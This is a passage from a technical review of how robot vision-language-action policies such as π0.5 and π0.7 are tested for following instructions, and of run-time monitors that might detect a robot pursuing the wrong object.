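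On the physical robot, π0.5 finished about nine in ten tasks when it began with the original object, but only about half when it began with the requested one. It may therefore also have had some trouble handling the requested objects, but it went for them so rarely that their completion rate is very uncertain.

The results do not show whether the policies took the scene shortcut or the instruction shortcut, because the original object may stand where the requested one stood in another training scene. To distinguish the two shortcuts, a physical test would need to keep those positions apart, as *Seeing Is Not Reaching* did in simulation, and record both which object the gripper approached and where it closed.

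### Reversing a familiar task

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 without fine-tuning it for the test. They wrote 14 scenarios for four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each scenario was a sequence of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying things away, opening furniture or wiping up a spill. The score was the share of individual instructions that the robot followed. π0.7 scored much higher than the earlier π0.5 and π0.6.

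These rooms were messy and offered many possible tasks, so the scene alone did not reveal what the robot should do. But wiping up a spill is what people usually do with one, so Ai and colleagues also asked the robot to do the opposite of what the training data showed.

In the training data, clearing a table means putting dishes in a bin for dirty dishes and trash in the trash can. In the reversed task, the robot had to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. There were seven dishes and utensils and five pieces of trash, with one point for each object in the requested container. The scoring rule implies the following scores for different ways of behaving:

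| Behaviour | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Follows the reversed instruction | 12 |
| Does the usual task | 0 |
| Picks a container at random | 6 on average |
| Puts everything in the trash can | 7 |
| Puts everything in the dish bin | 5 |

The reversed request is a strong test because following it and ignoring it lead to opposite results for every object. The robot has practised grasping dishes and trash and dropping things into both containers, so a lack of skill would not easily explain a low score. The request also uses much the same words as the normal one, so a policy that matched it to the most similar training instruction would do the usual task and score zero. But a score of 7 would be weak evidence of instruction following, since a robot could get it by throwing everything away.

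The other reversed task was to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge. Physical Intelligence had recorded many robots taking food from the fridge to the microwave, but none doing the reverse. The task is scored out of six points, four of which are for opening and closing the two doors. A robot could earn those four without moving the plate, so the two points for the plate are a better measure of whether it followed the instruction.

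The earlier models performed poorly on both reversed tasks, and π0.7 did considerably better. On the microwave task, however, the generated subgoal images were critical. The world model that generates them was trained on large numbers of web images, so a plate in a fridge is an ordinary image for it to produce. With that image, the policy no longer has to infer the reversed direction from the instruction alone. Success on this task is therefore partly due to the world model, and the task with dishes and trash is better evidence that π0.7 itself follows language.

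π0.7 and the earlier models all succeeded on simple instructions such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did better than they did on requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", which require the policy to compare several objects before it moves.

### Which tasks were unseen?

Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. They say they cannot be certain which tasks were unseen, because the training data is so large and varied that a related skill may appear in it under another label or as an incidental part of another task.

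The air fryer task shows how hard it is to check whether a task is new to a model. After "a lot of searching", Ai and colleagues found two of their own recordings in which a robot closes an air fryer, and others in DROID, an open collection of recordings of a single-arm robot. They consider these quite different from loading a sweet potato into the fryer. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video the arm opens the fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is structurally very close to the new task.

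The same doubt applies to the reversed tasks, though it matters less there. The data probably includes a recording of a robot putting a plate in a fridge. The test would still have some value, because the policy would have to choose the rarer behaviour when asked. But even a few incidental recordings could make that choice easier, as two added demonstrations per task did for π0.5 in the tests by Fang, Feng and colleagues.

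### Narrow fine-tuning and broad training

The two sets of results do not contradict each other. π0.5 did badly in both, and neither study tested π0.7 on target replacement after narrow fine-tuning. The studies differ in many ways, including the model, training data, rooms and scoring, so comparing them cannot show which difference made π0.7 better.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that broad training is not enough if narrow fine-tuning follows it. π0.5 had learned from many robots and homes before they fine-tuned it. At that point, its internal activations for the LIBERO-Object instructions grouped by the requested object. After fine-tuning, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. This fits the model's behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues note that it does not establish a cause.

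Performance before fine-tuning is also a poor guide to performance afterwards. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLA policies before and after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the policies attempted thousands of varied tasks in places such as homes, offices and factories. For the other test, each policy was fine-tuned on the same 100 demonstrations per task. The two rankings differed substantially on all three types of robot used in both tests. π0.7 was not among the policies, but its good results may not carry over after fine-tuning on a customer's own recordings.

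Developers still have good reason to fine-tune. After fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of trials on five tasks with a Franka arm. Without fine-tuning, no system in the study exceeded 13% in any task category, though the tasks in that test were more varied and often harder.

A fine-tuned policy can score well without using its instruction if each task has one fixed goal. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compared three VLA policies with ACT, an older policy that receives no instruction and learns one task at a time. ACT was the most stable of the four on a physical two-armed robot under familiar conditions.

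Who runs the test also matters. Physical Intelligence chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and ran the trials for its own model, π0.7. But it knows its training data better than anyone else, which helps it design tasks that go against that data. It also kept recordings of robots attempting its generalization tests out of the training data. Outside researchers have less to gain from a good result for π0.7, but they may set up someone else's policy badly, which may be why the BayesVLA and *APT* papers report such different results for π0.5. The best evidence would come from an outside group testing π0.7 in a setup that its developers agree is fair.

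### Blind comparisons and matched starting positions

In a simulator, two policies can start from exactly the same scene. On a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene by hand, and may place an object slightly more conveniently for the policy they hope will win. The person judging the trial may also score that policy more generously.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with blind comparisons. A central server assigns two policies to an evaluator at one of seven universities without naming them. The evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction and runs the policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. Scenes and instructions can change between comparisons because only the two policies within a pair need the same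 conditions.

A statistical model turns the preferences into a ranking. The standard choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

This treats all tasks alike, but two policies that both fail a very hard task give little information about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore add task difficulty to the model. Nguyen and colleagues do something similar with success rates, using

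$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

where β is the difficulty of the task. Suppose one policy's ability is 1 higher than another's. On a task where the weaker policy succeeds half the time, the stronger one should succeed about 73% of the time. On a task where the weaker one succeeds 2% of the time, the stronger one should reach only about 5%, and it would take many trials to notice the difference.

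To check their rankings, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators run all seven policies on each of the 612 tasks, for 4,284 rollouts. Rankings from the blind pairwise comparisons matched this exhaustive ranking more closely than rankings from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 pairs were enough for a good ranking. This check somewhat favours the pairwise method because the exhaustive ranking uses the same tasks. Still, the results are reasonable grounds for caution about judging a general-purpose policy by a few tasks in one laboratory.

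RoboColosseum extends this approach to 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, with hired operators and four types of robot. It also includes general-purpose AI models that control the robot through software commands. In 901 comparisons between such a model and a VLA policy, the general-purpose model made more progress 394 times, the VLA policy did so 265 times, and the rest were ties.

Neither project is designed to detect wrong goals. Evaluators choose their own tasks, so they do not systematically ask for something that conflicts with the training data. Target replacement changes one condition at a time, which Atreya and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do with their method. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by running two unidentified policies on the usual request and then on a request for another object in the same scene.

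### Scoring partial success

A success rate alone doesn't show how far a robot got before it failed. In one RoboColosseum task, the robot had to close a laptop. The policy MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly closed in 24 of 25 trials but closed it fully in only 7, a success rate of 28%. Another policy, G0.5, had a success rate of 0%. It touched the lid and began to lower it in every trial but failed to get it halfway down in 24.

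Progress scores show this difference, but like success rates, they do not always distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Evaluators' preferences do not solve this problem. Atreya and colleagues found that people often preferred one of two policies with equal progress because it moved more quickly or confidently, so they might well favor a robot that confidently delivers soup instead of butter.

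Tests of instruction following therefore need a separate record of which object the robot reached for, as in Jiang and colleagues' table. It also helps to write the scoring rules before the trials and to have someone who does not know which policy was running score the videos.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a policy takes the wrong object in 10 of 40 physical trials. The observed rate is 25%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which Nguyen and colleagues use for their success rates, gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the result:

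$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p̂* = 0.25 and *n* = 40, the middle of the interval is 0.272 and the distance to either end is 0.130, so the interval runs from about 14% to 40%. More trials narrow it slowly:

| Wrong-object failures | Trials | 95% interval |
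|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 11% to 47% |
| 10 | 40 | 14% to 40% |
| 25 | 100 | 18% to 34% |
| 100 | 400 | 21% to 29% |

RoboColosseum runs 25 trials for each fine-tuned task. A policy that never takes the wrong object in 25 trials could still take it about 13% of the time. Some published percentages are based on even fewer trials. LingBot-VLA v2 scored 0% on one of the drawer tasks because evaluators stopped after a single trial for safety and counted the 24 they did not run as failures.

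Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. If their true wrong-object rates are 10% and 25%, a standard test needs about 100 trials per policy to detect the difference four times out of five. *CriticHack* ran 120 hardware trials per policy, which was about the right number for the difference it found.

The percentages for Jiang and colleagues' physical robot all match whole numbers out of 120, which suggests 120 trials per policy. If so, π0.5's 95% intervals are 6% to 18% for going to the requested object and 73% to 87% for going to the original one. Both intervals include the simulated results, so the small differences between the simulated and physical results may be due to chance.

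The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated trials in one scene are not fully independent. Six scenes with five replacement objects each give only 30 combinations, so 120 trials would mean running each combination four times. If all four runs always ended the same way, the data would be only as informative as about 30 independent trials, and the interval for the requested object would widen to roughly 4% to 27%. Adding new scenes and objects is usually more informative than repeating the old ones. The main conclusion would still hold with the wider interval, because even 27% is far below what a policy that followed its instructions would achieve.

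### Can simulators replace some of these trials?

Running hundreds of physical trials per policy is expensive, so developers would like to compare policies mostly in simulation. *PolaRiS* (2025) tries to make simulated scenes more realistic by building them from real ones. A user scans a room, the robot and some objects, and software reconstructs their shape and appearance so that VLA policies can run in the simulated copy.

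*PolaRiS* judges a simulator partly by the correlation between simulated and real success rates, as studies of world models also do. Its other measure is rank violation, which counts mistakes in the order of policies by how much they matter. In its usual form, with *R* for a policy's real success rate and *N* policies, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]$$

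Suppose three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 45% of the time. If one simulator swaps only the best two, the worst ranking error is 0 percentage points for the first policy and 5 for each of the others, for an average of 3.3. If another simulator reverses the whole order, the average is 23.3. The first simulator would still be useful for ruling out the weakest policy.

Atreya and colleagues note that even hand-built simulators designed for visual and physical realism often cover few kinds of task, and that simulated results sometimes do not reflect how policies perform on real robots.

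A simulator may rank policies correctly by success rate but misrepresent why they fail. Suppose two policies are told to fetch butter, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. The simulator could rank them correctly but show the robot dropping the butter in trials where the real robot would have fetched soup. To test whether the simulator reproduces wrong-goal failures, researchers would also have to compare how often the robot fetches the wrong object in simulation and in reality.

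Jiang and colleagues' results are encouraging, but they are only a weak test of whether simulation predicts how policies behave on physical robots. π0.5 followed the new instruction more often than GR00T N1.7 both in simulation and on physical robots, but with only two policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right half the time. The simulated scenes were also not copies of the physical ones. The similar results therefore show that the same kind of failure develops in both settings, but not that a simulation of a particular kitchen would predict what a robot does there. *CriticHack* comes closer to showing this, because the same policies opened the wrong drawer more often after training with the learned reward, both in simulation and on a matching real cabinet.

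## Detecting a wrong goal while the robot is running

No set of tests can cover everything a user might ask for. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) combined the actions and objects of one LIBERO-Goal scene into 87 new instructions, 24 of them feasible. None of the four policies tested completed any of the 24. In 43 of its 87 rollouts, OpenVLA did or attempted a task from its training instead. Developers therefore also use run-time monitors, which assess each rollout as it happens and can stop the robot or call a person. Most monitors look for signs of trouble such as erratic movement, so they may miss a robot that smoothly fetches the wrong object.

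### What a monitor can measure

A monitor computes a score from the rollout so far and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the alarm time as

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

which is the earliest time *t* at which the score *s* of the rollout so far, τ_t, exceeds the threshold δ.

The score can come from the policy's internal activity. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) combines the activations from the policy's last layer into a list of numbers *e* at each step. A small network *g*, followed by a function σ that keeps the result between 0 and 1, rates how much this list resembles those from failed rollouts. The score is the running total:

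$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_k))$$

One probe learns to predict failure from rollouts labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when each failure began.

A monitor can also check the policy's predicted actions, which are often inconsistent in unfamiliar situations. Sampling many action chunks from the same image reveals the inconsistency but slows the robot down. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares successive chunks instead. If a policy predicts 50 actions and carries out 15 before predicting again, the two chunks overlap by 35 actions. The score is the average disagreement between the gripper positions predicted in the overlap, adjusted for speed and smoothed over time so that one change of direction does not trigger an alarm. VLA-FAIL also measures how far the policy's last-layer activations are from those on its training data, and raises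 an alarm if either score is too high. It needs no recorded failures and adds about 1 millisecond to π0.5's inference time of 77 milliseconds.

A VLM can judge the camera images. Liang and colleagues raise an alarm when Robometer's progress estimates fall over a short window of frames, with a correlation between estimated progress and time below −0.5. However, they count the rollout as a success if Robometer's success probability reaches 0.5. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), pairs a VLM that judges progress with a check for erratic actions.

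Finally, some robots generate a plan in words, such as the subtask sentences that guide π0.7. A monitor can turn "pick up the butter" into a condition, such as that the gripper must not close on anything else. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes such explicit specifications from heuristic scores like the ones above.

### Setting the threshold

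Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful rollouts. Developers record the highest score in each of *n* successes, sort these scores, and use the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and α is the false-alarm rate they will accept. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. Ignoring ties, the probability of a false alarm is therefore

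$$1 - \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 119 successes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 114th smallest score, and the probability is 6/120, or exactly 5%. With 20 successes, the threshold is the highest score, so one unusual success can raise it a lot. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated on 20 successes and found that such outliers made some detectors miss many failures.

The guarantee on the false-alarm rate no longer holds when conditions change. *SAFE* sets its threshold on familiar tasks and applies it to new ones. On three of five benchmarks, the false-alarm rate on successful rollouts of the new tasks exceeded the target.

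Combining detectors also weakens the guarantee, because two detectors with a 5% limit each can together raise false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. VLA-FAIL combines two detectors this way. With π0.5 on a physical robot, its false-alarm rate was 14% on a task with blocks and 33% on a task with a drawer. Both rates exceeded 10% even though the researchers had calibrated the detectors for these tasks.

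Because the guarantee covers only successful rollouts, it limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

### How accurate and how early the alarms are

On tasks it had not been trained on, the SAFE detector had an average AUROC of 0.78 in simulation and 0.64 on a physical arm (0.5 is chance). On tasks it had been trained on, it reached 0.87 with the same arm. LIBERO ends a rollout when the robot succeeds, so failures last longer, and a detector that only counted seconds would appear perfect. *SAFE* therefore compares the detector's LIBERO scores at the same moment in every rollout of a task.

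Liang and colleagues tested several VLM judges on 70 failures and 30 successes from a physical arm. The table gives averages over seven tasks. VLAC is another reward model, and GPT-5-mini is a general-purpose model.

| Judge | Failures detected | Successes that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 77% | 30% |
| RoboReward-4B | 69% | 37% |
| VLAC | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 0% |

Robometer has the best balance between detecting failures and avoiding false alarms, but its false alarms would still be a nuisance with a competent policy. If a robot succeeded in 90 of 100 rollouts, Robometer would detect about 8 of the 10 failures and interrupt 27 of the successes.

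On LIBERO, the SAFE detector flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step, before the arm had done anything wrong. These alarms must have been based on the starting scene or the instruction, perhaps because one of them indicated a hard task.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) compares a monitor that uses a policy's full activations with one that uses a smaller set of named features extracted from them. The full-activation monitor raised alarms sooner, but 29% to 38% of its alarms came before the failure had begun, compared with 7% to 21% for the feature-based monitor. A person responding to such an early alarm might see nothing wrong and let the robot continue. On a physical robot, the paper's monitor had an AUROC of 0.84, but the interval was wide (0.64 to 1.00) because the monitor had at most 14 failures per task to learn from.

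### Would these monitors notice the wrong object?

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that ignores its instruction if the policy's activations and actions remain consistent. This follows from the design, because an arm that moves steadily toward the soup produces action chunks that agree with one another even if the user asked for something else.

The activations may not look unusual either. Chen and colleagues found that when π0.5 did the wrong familiar task, its internal state usually resembled the state for the task it carried out. A detector that measures distance from the training data would probably find such a state normal. VLA-FAIL provides some evidence to the contrary, because its activation score tended to do better than its action score when policies fell back on default actions that did not suit the scene. How often the activation score detects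 a wrong-object rollout has to be measured.

The SAFE detector learns from labelled failures, so it could learn to recognize wrong-object rollouts if its training data included enough of them. The examples of failure in *SAFE* are missed grasps, imprecise insertions, unstable movements, frozen arms and dropped objects. The detector's AUROC covers all failures together, so it can be good overall even if performance on wrong-object failures is near random, as *CriticHack* showed for reward models.

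Some direct measurements exist for VLM judges, with mixed results. Liang and colleagues tested their monitor on drops, spills and stalled attempts. They show a wrong-object grasp only as an example, in which Robometer's progress estimate stayed low and the monitor flagged the failure. In a set of rollouts from *CriticHack*'s drawer task, however, Robometer's success probability exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. Liang and colleagues' monitor counts a probability of 0.5 or higher as a success, so it would have missed nearly all of those failures.

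A judge's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the objects involved. While π0 practised moving a bowl, RoboReward gave its top score to 45 failed attempts and only 6 successful ones, often because the robot had moved something other than the bowl. In a separate practice run, Robometer recognized 18 successes and accepted no failures. A judge that can tell a bowl from the objects around it may still confuse two drawers, so developers need to test it on the objects the robot will handle.

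### Identifying the object being approached

A more direct monitor would work out which object the arm is approaching and compare it with the instruction. An image-segmentation model could locate the objects, and the policy's next action chunk would show where the gripper is going. Because π0's chunks cover about a second, the monitor could raise an alarm before the gripper closes.

Such a monitor must also recognize the butter, so it may fail on the same unfamiliar objects as the policy. It also needs to allow for necessary detours, such as moving the soup to reach the butter behind it. When two objects are close together, the robot's path may not show which one it is reaching for until the last moment.

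OGAM uses the policy's attention instead of the gripper's path. At each prediction, it estimates which parts of the image influenced the action and assigns them to objects. It then calculates how much of that influence came from each of four groups: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. Because these groups describe roles rather than particular objects, OGAM can compare a rollout with a successful one of a similar task. It allows for differences in speed and stops the robot if the mismatch stays too large for 3 seconds.

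Darwish and colleagues tested OGAM and other kinds of monitor on rollouts with reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions, using the same stopping rule for each. The table gives the share of failures each monitor stopped. Each also wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful rollouts. UniVLA is another VLA policy. A dash means the signal was not available.

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
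| OGAM | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Attention on the named objects alone | 51% | 53% | 40% | 82% |
| Agreement between successive chunks | – | 93% | 88% | 82% |
| Policy uncertainty | 15% | – | 60% | 91% |
| Probe trained on labelled failures | 73% | 100% | 80% | 82% |

OGAM was the most consistent across the four policies. In most of the failures it didn't detect, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. This suggests that OGAM's weak point is detecting poor execution, which is encouraging for its use in detecting wrong goals. In one OpenVLA rollout, the policy stopped attending to the bowl and drawer named in the instruction and attended to a plate instead. OGAM stopped the robot after 5 seconds, the earliest its rule allows.

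But the detection rates combine all kinds of failure, and π0.5 had only 11 failures in total. The false-stop rates are low partly because the threshold was set on these same successes, so that about one in twenty exceeds it. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second rollout, when the robot may already be holding the wrong object.

The 87 new instructions would have been a harder test, but the policies never completed any of them. Darwish and colleagues report that their monitor rejected all 87 of OpenVLA's cases. Because none of these rollouts succeeded, the result does not show whether the monitor would let a good rollout of an unfamiliar request continue.

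The objects also stayed in their usual places, so the experiments did not test the instruction shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found that, in π0.5, attention from an object's name can follow the object to a new position while the arm goes to the old one. OGAM weights attention by its influence on the action, which may help, but a monitor that also checked the gripper's path would be safer. All of these results come from simulation. Detection fell by up to five percentage points when outlines from a segmentation model replaced the simulator's exact object outlines, although the gripper's outline still came from the simulator.

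### Comparing actions with and without the instruction

Another possible monitor would predict each action chunk twice, with and without the instruction, and measure the difference:

$$d = \lVert a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}} \rVert$$

If the policy predicts nearly the same action with and without the instruction early in a rollout, that would suggest that the scene alone is determining the movement. Counterfactual Action Guidance already computes both predictions, so a robot that uses it could run this check with almost no extra computation.

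A large difference is much harder to interpret. In the earlier guidance example, the instruction shifted the movement by 3 cm, but the gripper still moved toward the soup. A policy with an instruction shortcut would also produce a large difference, because it moves the arm to a remembered place when given the object's name.

Jiang and colleagues took a similar measurement inside four policies. They read out the actions implied by intermediate layers and calculated how much these changed when the instruction changed but the scene did not. Naming another visible object generally changed the actions more than naming an absent one, but the policies still mostly went for the original object. Random sentences changed the actions most, so the size of the change does not measure how well a policy follows instructions.

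A policy that follows instructions perfectly can also show little difference between the actions it predicts with and without the instruction. Once the arm is close to the butter, the image makes the task clear, and the policy may predict the same action either way. The check is therefore most useful at the start of a rollout, in scenes where several tasks are possible. To tell whether the instruction is moving the arm in the right direction, the monitor would also have to locate the named object.

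### Checking the movement against a stated plan

If the robot outputs each step in words, a monitor can compare that step with what the arm does. If the step is "pick up the butter" and the arm moves toward the soup, the monitor would raise an alarm. This comparison would catch a policy that doesn't follow its planner but not a planner that names the wrong object, so the monitor also has to compare each step with the user's original request.

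The planners in *LADDER* that check the camera image after each step can help detect a wrong goal. They can detect that the butter is not in the basket, but only after the robot has acted, and they sometimes misclassify an unfinished step as complete.

A monitor can raise the alarm sooner by predicting what will happen next, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* calls predictive monitoring. A world model could generate video of the next action chunk before the gripper touches anything, when predicted video is probably most reliable. The monitor could then check whether the gripper would end up at the butter.
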